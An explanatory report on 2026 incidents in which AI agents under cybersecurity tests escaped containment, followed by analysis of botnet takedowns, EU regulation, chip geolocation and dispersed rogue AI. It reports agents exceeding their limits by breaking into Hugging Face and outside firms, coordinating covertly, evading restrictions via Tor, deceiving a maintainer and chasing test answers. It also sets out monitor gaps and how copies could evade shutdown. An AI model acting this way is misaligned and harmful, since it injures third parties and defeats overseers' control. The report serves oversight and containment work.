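OpenAI filtered its sandboxes' access to the internet. They couldn't connect directly, but they could fetch software packages through a service on OpenAI's network that had internet access. The isolation failed because the agents found previously unknown flaws in that service.

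None of the three used an air gap. Anthropic meant its tests to have no internet access and told the model so in its instructions, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security company that ran the test environment, left the connection open. AISI deliberately left the internet on so that agents could download tools and show what they could do.

### From a missing file to a break-in

The trouble at OpenAI began two months before the intrusion. On 8 May, an agent in a training run needed documents from the internet and tried and failed to get them through the package service. On 12 May, another agent left a note in the service asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and wrote their own, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were exchanging messages through it. On 26 May, some of them reached the internet.

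OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic brought the package service down. OpenAI found that the agents had taken control of the service. It rebuilt the service with tighter settings and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

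Agents first got through 18 days after the failed attempt of 8 May. After the rebuild, it took them 35 hours from their first failed attempt. An internal research model did most of what followed. OpenAI had trained it while the message board and the internet access existed, which may explain part of the difference.

| Time in July 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
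| 9 July | They take over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, and use it as a base |
| 10 July, 09:41 | They find 14 working Hugging Face logins exposed online |
| 11 July, 04:38 | They obtain the first internal secrets from Hugging Face |
| 11 July, 16:07 | They run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action of the campaign |
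| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity on its own network |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They ran commands on 41 servers in all and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected logins for databases, cloud services and the company's internal messaging. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected to the test.

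MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that two attempts to enter Hugging Face's main database failed because it accepted connections only from approved addresses. The agents worked from temporary machines that kept disappearing, but this only delayed them, because each time they downloaded their tools again and carried on.

### What the agents were after

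The agents were looking for the answers to their test, ExploitGym. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the intrusion.

Most of the agents already had the answer to their task, which is easy to work out from code that ExploitGym's developers had published. But some had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the grading would also check how they found the answer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so breaking into Hugging Face couldn't have raised their scores.

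Some agents objected. One described the plan as "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning. Another paused over a similar doubt, then continued when a fellow agent messaged it to go ahead. A few left the message board, and some acted to stop others from transferring private data. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agents ran every destructive cloud command only as a simulation. The agents were trying to pass a test and don't seem to have wanted to damage anything, but they kept gaining access against OpenAI's wishes, which is enough to count as runaway AI.

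### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face's monitoring software uses language models to sort security signals. It detected an attack by connecting several weak signals, but it didn't mark the alert as critical, so the on-call team didn't get an immediate page. The agents had entered on a Saturday, and Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday 13 July.

Safety filters then slowed the investigation. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models (Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Forlini), but their filters blocked much of the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. OpenAI had switched off the equivalent filters on the agents for the test. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2, run on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

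Losing access to Hugging Face didn't stop the agents, because they were still running at OpenAI. From 13 to 19 July they attacked OpenAI's own network. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the tests came at 12:03 on Sunday 19 July. By 14:43, agents had begun reading 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Just before 16:00 they took full control of a server, and by 16:48 they had created an administrator account. At 17:34, one agent solved a test task in the intended way. Three minutes later, responders began stopping the tests.

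OpenAI's staff connected the two incidents the next day, when they found Hugging Face logins among the files the agents had saved. They contacted Hugging Face again, and it recognised two of the logins as ones it had already replaced after the break-in. The companies could share what they knew without a court order or a foreign government's involvement. Schneier writes that the episode would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company.

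### Anthropic's three organisations and AISI's 19 actions

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and had identified the three incidents by the next day. The two organisations it could reach hadn't noticed anything.

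The models had to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network, and they mostly took the real systems they came across for part of the exercise. They responded differently to signs that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, and continued. It reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, then talked itself into believing that it was in a simulation. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it before the website's security system removed it automatically.
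- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

An ordinary identity check slowed Mythos 5 the most. To publish the package, it needed an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. It tried several ways of getting money to pay for a number, but failed. Eventually it found an email provider that didn't require a phone number.

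AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to put pressure on the volunteer in charge, who refused.

The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the website that hosts the project, so the restrictions led to its detection even though they didn't stop it. Within about an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

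| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended connection | filtered | none | open |
| Actual connection | open, once agents had passed the filter | open by mistake | open |
| Time before the alert or review that ended it | 11 days after the rebuild | about three months | three days |
| Time from then until the tests stopped | 5.6 hours until OpenAI began stopping them | same day | about an hour |

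### Why minutes matter more than milliseconds

Distance played no noticeable part in any of the three cases. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* records a peak of 7,677 recovered actions on 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds. If each had waited 200 milliseconds for a round trip to the far side of the Earth, the waits would have totalled 26 minutes, less than 2% of the day. Several agents worked at once, so the real delay would have been even smaller.

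The program that the agents left on Hugging Face's servers checked for new instructions every five seconds, an interval 25 times as long as the 200-millisecond round trip. Since the agents accepted that delay by choice, a slower network would hardly have hindered them.

Bandwidth didn't help contain the models either. They stayed on OpenAI's computers and sent commands, so they didn't need to move any weights. The private dataset they downloaded was 731 MB, which takes about ten minutes even at 10 megabits per second.

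The time people took to respond made a far larger difference:

actions before the stop ≈ actions per minute × minutes until the stop

At the pace of 11 July, agents would take about 160 actions in 30 minutes and about 1,800 in the 5.6 hours between OpenAI's alert and its first attempt to stop the tests. Responding within 30 minutes would have prevented more than 90% of those actions, whereas adding 200 milliseconds to each would have prevented fewer than 2%. If OpenAI had stopped the tests at 12:33 on 19 July, it would also have prevented the worst actions, because the agents would have had no chance to read the 956 secrets or take over the server.

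In all three cases, noticing the problem took longer than stopping it. AISI took three days to notice that it had to end its runs, then an hour to end them. Anthropic took months to notice. OpenAI had noticed parts of the problem by late May but had not yet decided to stop.

### Towards automatic shutdown

OpenAI now requires an AI monitor to read models' written reasoning during all trial-and-error training and all tests that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something worrying. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

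Under this rule, a test stops unless somebody can show that it's safe. That reverses the decision of 27 June, when responders knew that agents were misbehaving but let the test continue because nobody saw a need to stop it.

OpenAI is also working on a system that ends tests if nobody answers the page. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026) reports the company's longer-term goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Such procedures would remove the human response time and work equally well on a Sunday. But every false alarm would interrupt somebody's work, which may be why OpenAI plans them only for severe cases.

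An automatic shutdown can't help if the monitor misses the problem. OpenAI says its present system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor after studying this incident. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its monitor on 40 simulated attacks in ten trials, it never caught 20 of them and caught only eight in every trial. Those attacks were designed for the test, so they may have been harder to spot than agents that openly called themselves a "swarm".

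OpenAI no longer lets high-risk tests reach the internet through another service, except to use cached web content in specific cases, and it puts two independent layers of network controls around them. It also paused some training to strengthen its security, and its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold in late August. AISI now requires a reason for every test with internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during the test. Hugging Face changed its alerts so that serious ones page someone within minutes on any day of the week.

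### Were these just badly designed tests?

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and reported it to the police before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt, but that is hard to reconcile with this order of events.

A more serious objection is that the tests invited this behaviour. An expert quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) compares OpenAI's test to locking a student in a room for the weekend with instructions to do bad things. OpenAI had switched off safeguards and set tasks that may have been impossible. AISI hadn't told its agents what they were forbidden to do online, and some of its instructions wrongly suggested that the task had no permitted solution. Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values.

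Good evidence supports this objection. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack other systems fell more than a hundredfold. None of the three organisations reported a model copying its own weights elsewhere, which a runaway AI would need to do to survive a shutdown. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of whether an AI in ordinary use would try to escape.

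The objection explains why the agents tried, but it doesn't explain why they succeeded. A barrier is weak if it holds only when the model has no reason to test it, and a person who wanted to release a runaway AI could switch off the safeguards too. AISI found that some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. The problem also wasn't limited to one faulty set-up. Constantin (2026) reports in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that OpenAI disclosed two further incidents on the same day as AISI, and that in one of them a model broke into a real website. A researcher quoted by Scientific American expects such events to become more common and suspects that some companies have been less open about them. Schneier points out that the Morris worm of 1988 was also an experiment that escaped from the lab.

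In one respect, containment was easier in these tests than it would be elsewhere, because OpenAI controlled the machines its models ran on and needed nobody's permission to switch them off. It still took until 25 July to stop all training and use of the research model. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, OpenAI found and shut down one more version from the same family.

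## Botnet takedowns and the EU AI Act: whom borders slow down

Stopping copies of an AI on hijacked servers in a dozen countries would be harder than stopping OpenAI's agents was. Somebody would have to persuade or compel the owners of those servers to shut them down, under different laws in each country. Police have faced this problem with botnets.

### Why a packet needs no permission

Data crosses the internet in small packets, each labelled with a destination address. A router reads the address and passes the packet to a neighbouring network that leads towards it. The networks' owners have agreed in advance to carry each other's traffic, so nobody has to approve a packet at the border. Most countries let nearly everything through, but governments can add checks. China filters much of its international traffic, and Iran probably blocked connections to Stuxnet's command servers in 2010.

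A warrant, by contrast, has no force of its own abroad. If a French judge orders the seizure of a server in Canada, French police have to ask Canada for help, usually through a procedure called mutual legal assistance:

1. Investigators write a request that describes the crime and the evidence they need, and often have it translated.
2. A central authority, typically the justice ministry, checks the request and sends it to its counterpart abroad.
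3. The counterpart checks it against its own law. Many countries help only if the act is a crime there too.
4. A local court or prosecutor orders the search or seizure, and local police carry it out.
5. The evidence goes back through the same offices.

The Budapest Convention of 2001 is the main treaty for such requests in computer crime. It had 82 parties by May 2026, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026), but Russia and China are not among them. The convention requires a fast response when data might disappear, but the Cybercrime Convention Committee's *T-CY assessment report* (2014) found that replies normally took six to 24 months and that investigators abandoned many cases. Requests were often incomplete or badly translated.

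Police forces also contact each other directly, 10 to 50 times as often as they use the formal procedure. Direct contact works well for sharing what they already know. Anything that needs a court order in the other country, such as a forced search, still requires a formal request.

### Faster ways to get data

The EU has created a much faster procedure for its members. Since 18 August 2026, a court or prosecutor in one member state can order a service provider in another to hand over data directly. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) warns that many member states hadn't fully implemented the rules by that date. The times below come from the European Commission's *E-evidence*, except for the 2014 range. The last column shows how many hops an AI could make in the same time if every hop succeeded and took 54 minutes, as in Palisade's experiment.

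| Procedure | Time to get the data | Hops in that time |
|---|---|---|
| New EU order, emergency | 8 hours | 8 |
| New EU order, ordinary case | 10 days | 266 |
| Older EU procedure (European Investigation Order) | up to 120 days | 3,200 |
| Mutual legal assistance, Commission's average | 10 months | about 8,100 |
| Mutual legal assistance, 2014 assessment | 6 to 24 months | about 4,900 to 19,500 |

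In the United States, by contrast, the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets authorities compel a provider within US jurisdiction to hand over data wherever it is stored. The act also allows agreements under which foreign police can send requests straight to American companies. Daskal (2026), in *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act*, notes that only the United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements and that talks with the EU and Canada have stalled. The British agreement came into force three years after it was signed, according to the legal publication Lawfare. *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* reports that British authorities made more than 20,000 requests under it in two years, or about 27 a day, mostly to intercept communications.

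A second protocol to the Budapest Convention would allow wider direct access. The Council of Europe adopted it in 2021, but CADE's *Costa Rica ratifies Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* describes Costa Rica as the fourth country to ratify it, and four ratifications were too few to bring it into force.

These faster procedures only provide data, such as the name of the customer who rented a server. To get a foreign company to switch the server off, police still need formal assistance or the company's cooperation. A hosting company can usually close an account under its own contract as soon as it believes the complaint, so a well-documented email may stop a copy of an AI months before a court order could.

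### Emotet: 29 months of preparation

Emotet appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing bank logins. It spread through email attachments, and its operators later rented out access to the infected computers, including to criminals who used ransomware. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes several hundred servers around the world that managed the infected machines and helped the network survive attempts to shut it down.

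BornCity's *German BKA initiate a takedown of Emotet malware infrastructure* (2021) reports that German police and prosecutors began their investigation in August 2018 and found some of the servers in Germany. Data from those servers led them to others elsewhere in Europe, where they had to request more data through legal assistance. Schneier on Security's *Police Have Disrupted the Emotet Botnet* likewise reports more than two years of coordinated work.

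On 26 January 2021, 29 months after the German case began, authorities from the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine acted together against the network. They coordinated because the operators could otherwise have rebuilt it from servers in a country that hadn't acted yet. German police seized 17 servers in Germany, and authorities in the Netherlands, Lithuania and Ukraine seized more at Germany's request. Two of the three main servers were in the Netherlands, according to a Dutch police statement quoted by Krebs on Security (2021). In Ukraine, investigators took control of the network from a suspected operator.

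A Swiss researcher who tracked the botnet counted 98 active control servers before the operation and 20 afterwards. The police may have controlled some of those 20, because they needed working servers for the next step.

Infected computers regularly contacted Emotet's servers for updates. The police replaced the malware on the servers they controlled with a file of their own, and the infected computers downloaded it automatically. The file stopped the operators from reaching those computers and connected the computers to a police server instead. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that investigators had identified about 1.6 million infected computers worldwide, 45,000 of them in the United States. *Emotet malware forcibly removed today by German police update* (Dissent, 2021) reports that a module in the police update uninstalled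 Emotet on 25 April, 89 days after the takedown.

The police thus reached computers in countries whose authorities had taken no part in the operation. Borders slowed the preparation, but the file then spread across them as easily as the malware had. The Justice Department stresses that foreign police had placed the file only on servers within their own jurisdictions, and that it affected only what Emotet's operators had installed.

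The rest of the clean-up relied on notifications, which were slower. The FBI notified more than 20 American hosting companies, and its staff abroad notified authorities in more than 50 countries. In Germany, police passed the addresses of infected machines to the national cybersecurity agency. The agency informed network operators, who were asked to tell their customers. The police file did not remove other malware from the computers.

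Emotet returned on 15 November 2021, and *Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021) describes the new infections. Researchers at Cisco Talos traced its return to another botnet, TrickBot, whose control servers ordered infected computers to install a new version of Emotet. Microsoft and US Cyber Command had attacked TrickBot in October 2020 without destroying it. Emotet's core group was widely believed to be in Russia, beyond the reach of the eight countries. The takedown, which took twenty-nine months to prepare, stopped new Emotet infections for a little under ten months.

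### Would the same method work against an AI?

The Emotet cleanup relied on infected machines accepting instructions from a central server. The Toronto worm's copies on ordinary computers similarly depend on other machines to run their model, so police who seized those machines could cut the copies off and perhaps send them harmless instructions.

Copies that carry their own weights, like the ones in Palisade's chain, offer no such channel. Police would have to find and stop each machine separately. One missed machine could restart the outbreak, just as Emotet returned through a botnet that had survived. An AI also wouldn't need criminals in Russia to rebuild it, as long as one copy could still find new targets.

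The difficulty of taking down a botnet depends heavily on where the important machines are. In May 2026 Dutch police took down a botnet called Asocks (NL Times, *NCSC and Dutch police disrupt global botnet controlled via Netherlands-based servers*, 2026) after a security researcher tipped off the Dutch cybersecurity centre, the NCSC. NCSC (2026) says the botnet had at least 17 million infected devices, but all 200 servers behind it were in the Netherlands. Police seized several of them from a hosting company, which then took the botnet offline.

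| | Emotet, January 2021 | Asocks, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Infected devices | about 1.6 million | at least 17 million |
| Control servers | several hundred, in many countries | 200, all in the Netherlands |
| Who took them down | authorities from eight countries | Dutch authorities and a hosting company |
| Malware on the devices | removed through Emotet's own updates | no removal announced |

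Asocks had more than ten times as many infected devices, yet one country could shut it down. For a runaway AI, the number of copies would probably matter less than how many countries host the machines that the other copies depend on.

Even well-prepared takedowns often have to be repeated. The Dutch police's *Operation Endgame* describes a 2026 action in which five countries and several companies took two password-stealing programs offline "again", along with more than a hundred servers and domains. The same campaign has disrupted dozens of criminal networks since 2024. Repeated takedowns are useful against criminals, who lose money each time, but they would be less reassuring against an AI that kept spreading between interruptions.

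### The European Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic

Regulators have a simpler target than police because they can act against the company that developed the AI. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign developers that offer their models in Europe, so the European Commission can question an American company without first asking the US government.

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. By 26 August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

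In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the attacks by their agents. According to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office's requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

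The Commission may now open formal investigations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that these could begin that month or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. Violations can cost a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

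### Does the AI Act cover a test that escapes?

Lawyers disagree about whether the act applies to these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The agents attacked outside organisations during internal tests, and some used unreleased models. If the exemption applies, the developer's duties begin when it offers the model to customers, and other laws, such as those against hacking, govern accidents in the laboratory.

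The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent inside Hugging Face's servers was no longer in a simulation. But the act defines such testing as something a company does to gather data about how a system performs, which fits a planned trial much better than an unplanned escape.

The stronger reply applies to models already on sale. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life, so internal tests of a released model shouldn't fall outside the law. Stanciuc reports a related argument from people familiar with the Commission's thinking, who say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument is weakest for unreleased research models like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and outside supervision may matter most for these models.

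The dispute has become more pressing because the problem extends beyond two companies. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a test. The AI Office also has limited staff for such work, with 40 of its 140 staff members working on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

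If the Commission opens its investigations in December, more than four months will have passed since OpenAI's disclosure. That is far too slow to interrupt an attack, but the threat of a fine could still persuade companies to improve their tests before the next one. The threat would not affect copies that had already left a company's machines.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

Many of the legal routes above depend on governments that already cooperate. When an attack comes from a rival country, investigators may not know whether the government there ordered it, criminals launched it or an AI that had escaped from a test carried it out.

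In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Through the channel, US officials could ask Beijing whether a Chinese laboratory had lost control of a model, or warn Beijing about an American one. A quick answer could prevent retaliation and give the other side technical details for stopping an attack.

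A message through the channel wouldn't by itself give American police any power over a server in Shenzhen. Each government would also have to admit an embarrassing failure, possibly before it understood what had happened. A government would hear about a case only after the company had traced it, so the channel would help most with incidents that last days or weeks.

### How borders can help

Legal borders also give defenders some advantages. Most advanced AI chips are in a few countries and belong to identifiable companies, so those countries' governments have authority over a large share of the machines that could run a powerful model. A government can require the companies to check their customers, watch for unexplained use of their chips and disconnect a machine on request. It can impose these requirements before an incident, when slow international procedures matter less.

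A company's home country can often influence its operations abroad, as the CLOUD Act already allows for data. Governments can also restrict foreign access to technology. China Daily's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026) reports that Virkkunen responded to a US cut in AI access by calling Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". If even allies can lose access, a government could probably act quickly against foreign customers whose machines were running a dangerous AI.

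The weakness of this argument is that defenders need cooperation from nearly every country, while an AI needs only one with usable hardware and slow or unwilling authorities. It wouldn't have to understand international law to end up there. If it spread at random and some governments removed copies faster than others, the surviving copies would concentrate in the slower countries.

How serious this is depends on the model's size. A model that runs on one consumer graphics card could survive almost anywhere, but one that needs hundreds of connected GPUs could run in only a few places, and the governments that regulate those places could coordinate in advance.

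### Using latency to locate a chip

Governments can regulate chips by country only if they know which country the chips are in. Smuggling makes this difficult, since a buyer can declare one destination and send the hardware to another. One way to check is to measure how long a chip takes to reply to a signal. Because signals can't travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

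A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back the result. The random number prevents the owner from preparing an answer in advance, and the signature shows that the answer came from the right chip. If the reply arrives after t seconds and signals travel at speed v, then

distance ≤ v × t / 2.

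The division by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. Any time the chip spends signing only means the true distance is shorter than the limit.

Suppose a company says its chip is in Singapore, and a server there receives a valid reply from the chip after 5 milliseconds. At the speed of light in fibre, about 200,000 km per second, the chip is at most 500 km away. Radio links are faster than fibre, so a cautious inspector would use the speed of light in a vacuum and get 750 km. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. Even a straight radio link would need about 13 milliseconds for the round trip, so the chip can't be in China. It could still be in Malaysia or Indonesia.

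A slow reply proves much less, because one that takes 40 milliseconds could come from a chip in China or from one in Singapore behind a congested connection. Owners can add delay but can't remove it, so the test can confirm that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away. Inspectors would need servers reasonably close to where the chips are supposed to be. They would also have to trust the hardware, because someone who extracted the secret key could leave a small computer in Singapore to answer for the chip.

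Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, has built optional software that uses this principle to estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had demonstrated the software privately but not yet released it. Nvidia planned to offer it first for its Blackwell chips, which have better security features than earlier generations. The software could help honest owners keep track of their hardware, but smugglers can choose not to install it.

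The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on export-controlled AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. It would also require exporters to report chips that ended up in the wrong place. It was still a bill when Reuters described Nvidia's software.

With location checks, a government would know which chips its own authorities could reach in an emergency and which would require help from abroad. The checks wouldn't reveal what the chips were computing, so a GPU in Virginia would still pass after an AI had hijacked it.

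## RAND's study of a dispersed AI: where the chips are and whether they can be switched off

Once a government knows where a chip is, somebody still has to switch it off. This is manageable if an AI runs only in a few dozen large buildings, but may be impossible if it runs in thousands of offices and homes. Vermeer (2025), a scientist at RAND, asked in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world. He found nothing that would reliably work. Whether an AI could spread that widely depends partly on where the world's AI chips are.

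### Where the chips are

Epoch AI measures AI computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 data-centre GPUs that could do the same work. Its *Largest AI Data Center* puts the world total at 20.2 million on 31 March 2026. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

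A small number of sites hold much of it. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the total. In late 2025, Epoch AI had counted 13 large American sites with about 15%, but the two numbers don't show a trend, because the later count includes many more sites. Some of the remaining 56% may also be at large sites, since the database doesn't cover all of them.

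The best figures by country are older. In a 2025 database of more than 500 AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that about 75% of the computing power was in the United States and 15% in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a machine's location doesn't show who uses it, because customers can rent many of these systems remotely. That hardly matters for a shutdown, since the owner of a machine in Virginia can switch it off wherever the customer is.

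The companies that develop the leading models probably use less than half of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If OpenAI and its rivals all stopped their models, most of the world's AI chips would probably keep running.

### Why the largest sites follow electricity

The largest AI sites need more than 1,000 megawatts, enough for a city the size of San Diego, according to Epoch AI. Few local grids have that much to spare. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* reports that the Colossus supercomputer in Memphis relied on mobile generators in 2025 because the grid couldn't supply enough power. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, Epoch AI found, so finding enough electricity is getting harder.

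Developers can build data centers far from their users because distance adds little delay to a chatbot's replies. A site 2,000 km away adds about 20 milliseconds to a round trip, while the model takes seconds to write its answer.

Distance matters more for services that need many short exchanges. If a web page needs 20 round trips one after another, a server 2,000 km away adds 0.4 seconds, and one 15,000 km away adds 3 seconds. Companies therefore keep copies of websites and videos in many smaller data centres near their users. Laws that require data to stay in a country also lead companies to use data centres closer to their users.

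### Two sites that failed in 2025

On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's northern Virginia data centres disrupted Snapchat, Signal and many other services. A bug in Amazon's software had emptied the address record of a widely used database, so programs could not find it even though it still worked. Amazon restored the record within about three hours, but customers had trouble starting new virtual machines for most of the day.

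Most virtual machines that were already running kept working. Customers with a current copy of their data in another region could switch to it, while those who depended entirely on Virginia had to wait. Some Amazon functions in other regions also failed because they relied on systems in Virginia.

The damage was worse in South Korea. On 26 September 2025, a battery fire at the government's data centre in Daejeon stopped 647 government systems. The fire directly disabled 96 of them, and staff switched off the rest to protect them. Most of the 647 were still down a week later. Officials planned to rebuild the 96 at another data centre, in Daegu.

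The fire also destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files. The government had no copy elsewhere, reportedly because the storage system was too large to back up. Limited bandwidth would have slowed a backup but not prevented it. The first full copy would have taken 79 days at 1 gigabit per second, or about eight days at 10 gigabits, and later backups would have needed to transfer only the changes.

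A runaway AI could prepare for such a loss much more easily, because its weights are a far smaller file. A working copy in another region would have let it survive both accidents. Shutting down a whole region to stop it would also cut off the services that Amazon's customers lost in October.

### Could a rogue population live on small clusters?

METR argued in 2024 that a population of rogue AIs could run on small, scattered clusters of GPUs. To shut the AIs down, the authorities would have to find these clusters as well as close the largest data centres.

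Air and colleagues likewise conclude that such a population would have "no single off switch". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that no organisation would have the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere. A company might believe it had retired copies that were still running, and others could trace those copies' actions back to the company.

The argument depends on how much hardware a capable model needs. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes a cluster of only a few. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence.

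The table shows the minimum number of 80 GB GPUs that can hold each model's weights. It leaves out the extra memory a model needs while running. Power is about 1.6 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling.

| Model | Weights | GPUs | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 to 54 GB | 1 | 1.6 kW |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 119 GB | 2 | 3.3 kW |
| A model of one terabyte | 1 TB | 13 | 21 kW |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, four-bit version | 1.4 TB | 18 | 29 kW |

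A thousand copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about 18,000 GPUs, less than a thousandth of the world's AI computing power. Governments therefore couldn't deprive the copies of the computing power they need by controlling 71% of the chips, or even 99%. METR's argument holds up well on this point.

It is weaker on whether the copies could stay hidden. Eighteen linked GPUs are expensive, and their owner would probably notice someone else using them. Renting them would cost roughly $13,000 to $26,000 a month at $1 to $2 an hour each, and the rental company could close the account. A model that fits on one GPU could be hidden in far more places, but it makes more mistakes, as Qwen3.6-27B did in Palisade's tests. This trade-off will matter less if small models keep improving.

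### Finding hidden chips by their electricity

A cluster's power use also reveals its presence. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates whether American utilities could find secret sites that train models in breach of a treaty. A runaway AI with its own hardware would leave similar traces.

The smallest site in the study has 16 H100s, the maximum that could go unregistered under MIRI's draft agreement. It uses about 26 kilowatts including cooling, as much as 20 American homes, so it would stand out in a residential area.

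High consumption alone doesn't identify a site among businesses, because about 943,000 American commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts. But most businesses use far less power at night, while a training site runs around the clock. Engineers measure this with the load factor:

load factor = average power ÷ peak power.

A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5. Among 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. Parshall concludes that utilities could easily spot a site with its own meter.

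They could sometimes detect it without reading that meter. When a 16-GPU site switches on, the load on the local supply line jumps by 26 kilowatts. Ordinary equipment can cause larger jumps during the day, but at night this one is seven to eight times the background noise. Comparing meters at several points along the line can make the jump visible during the day too.

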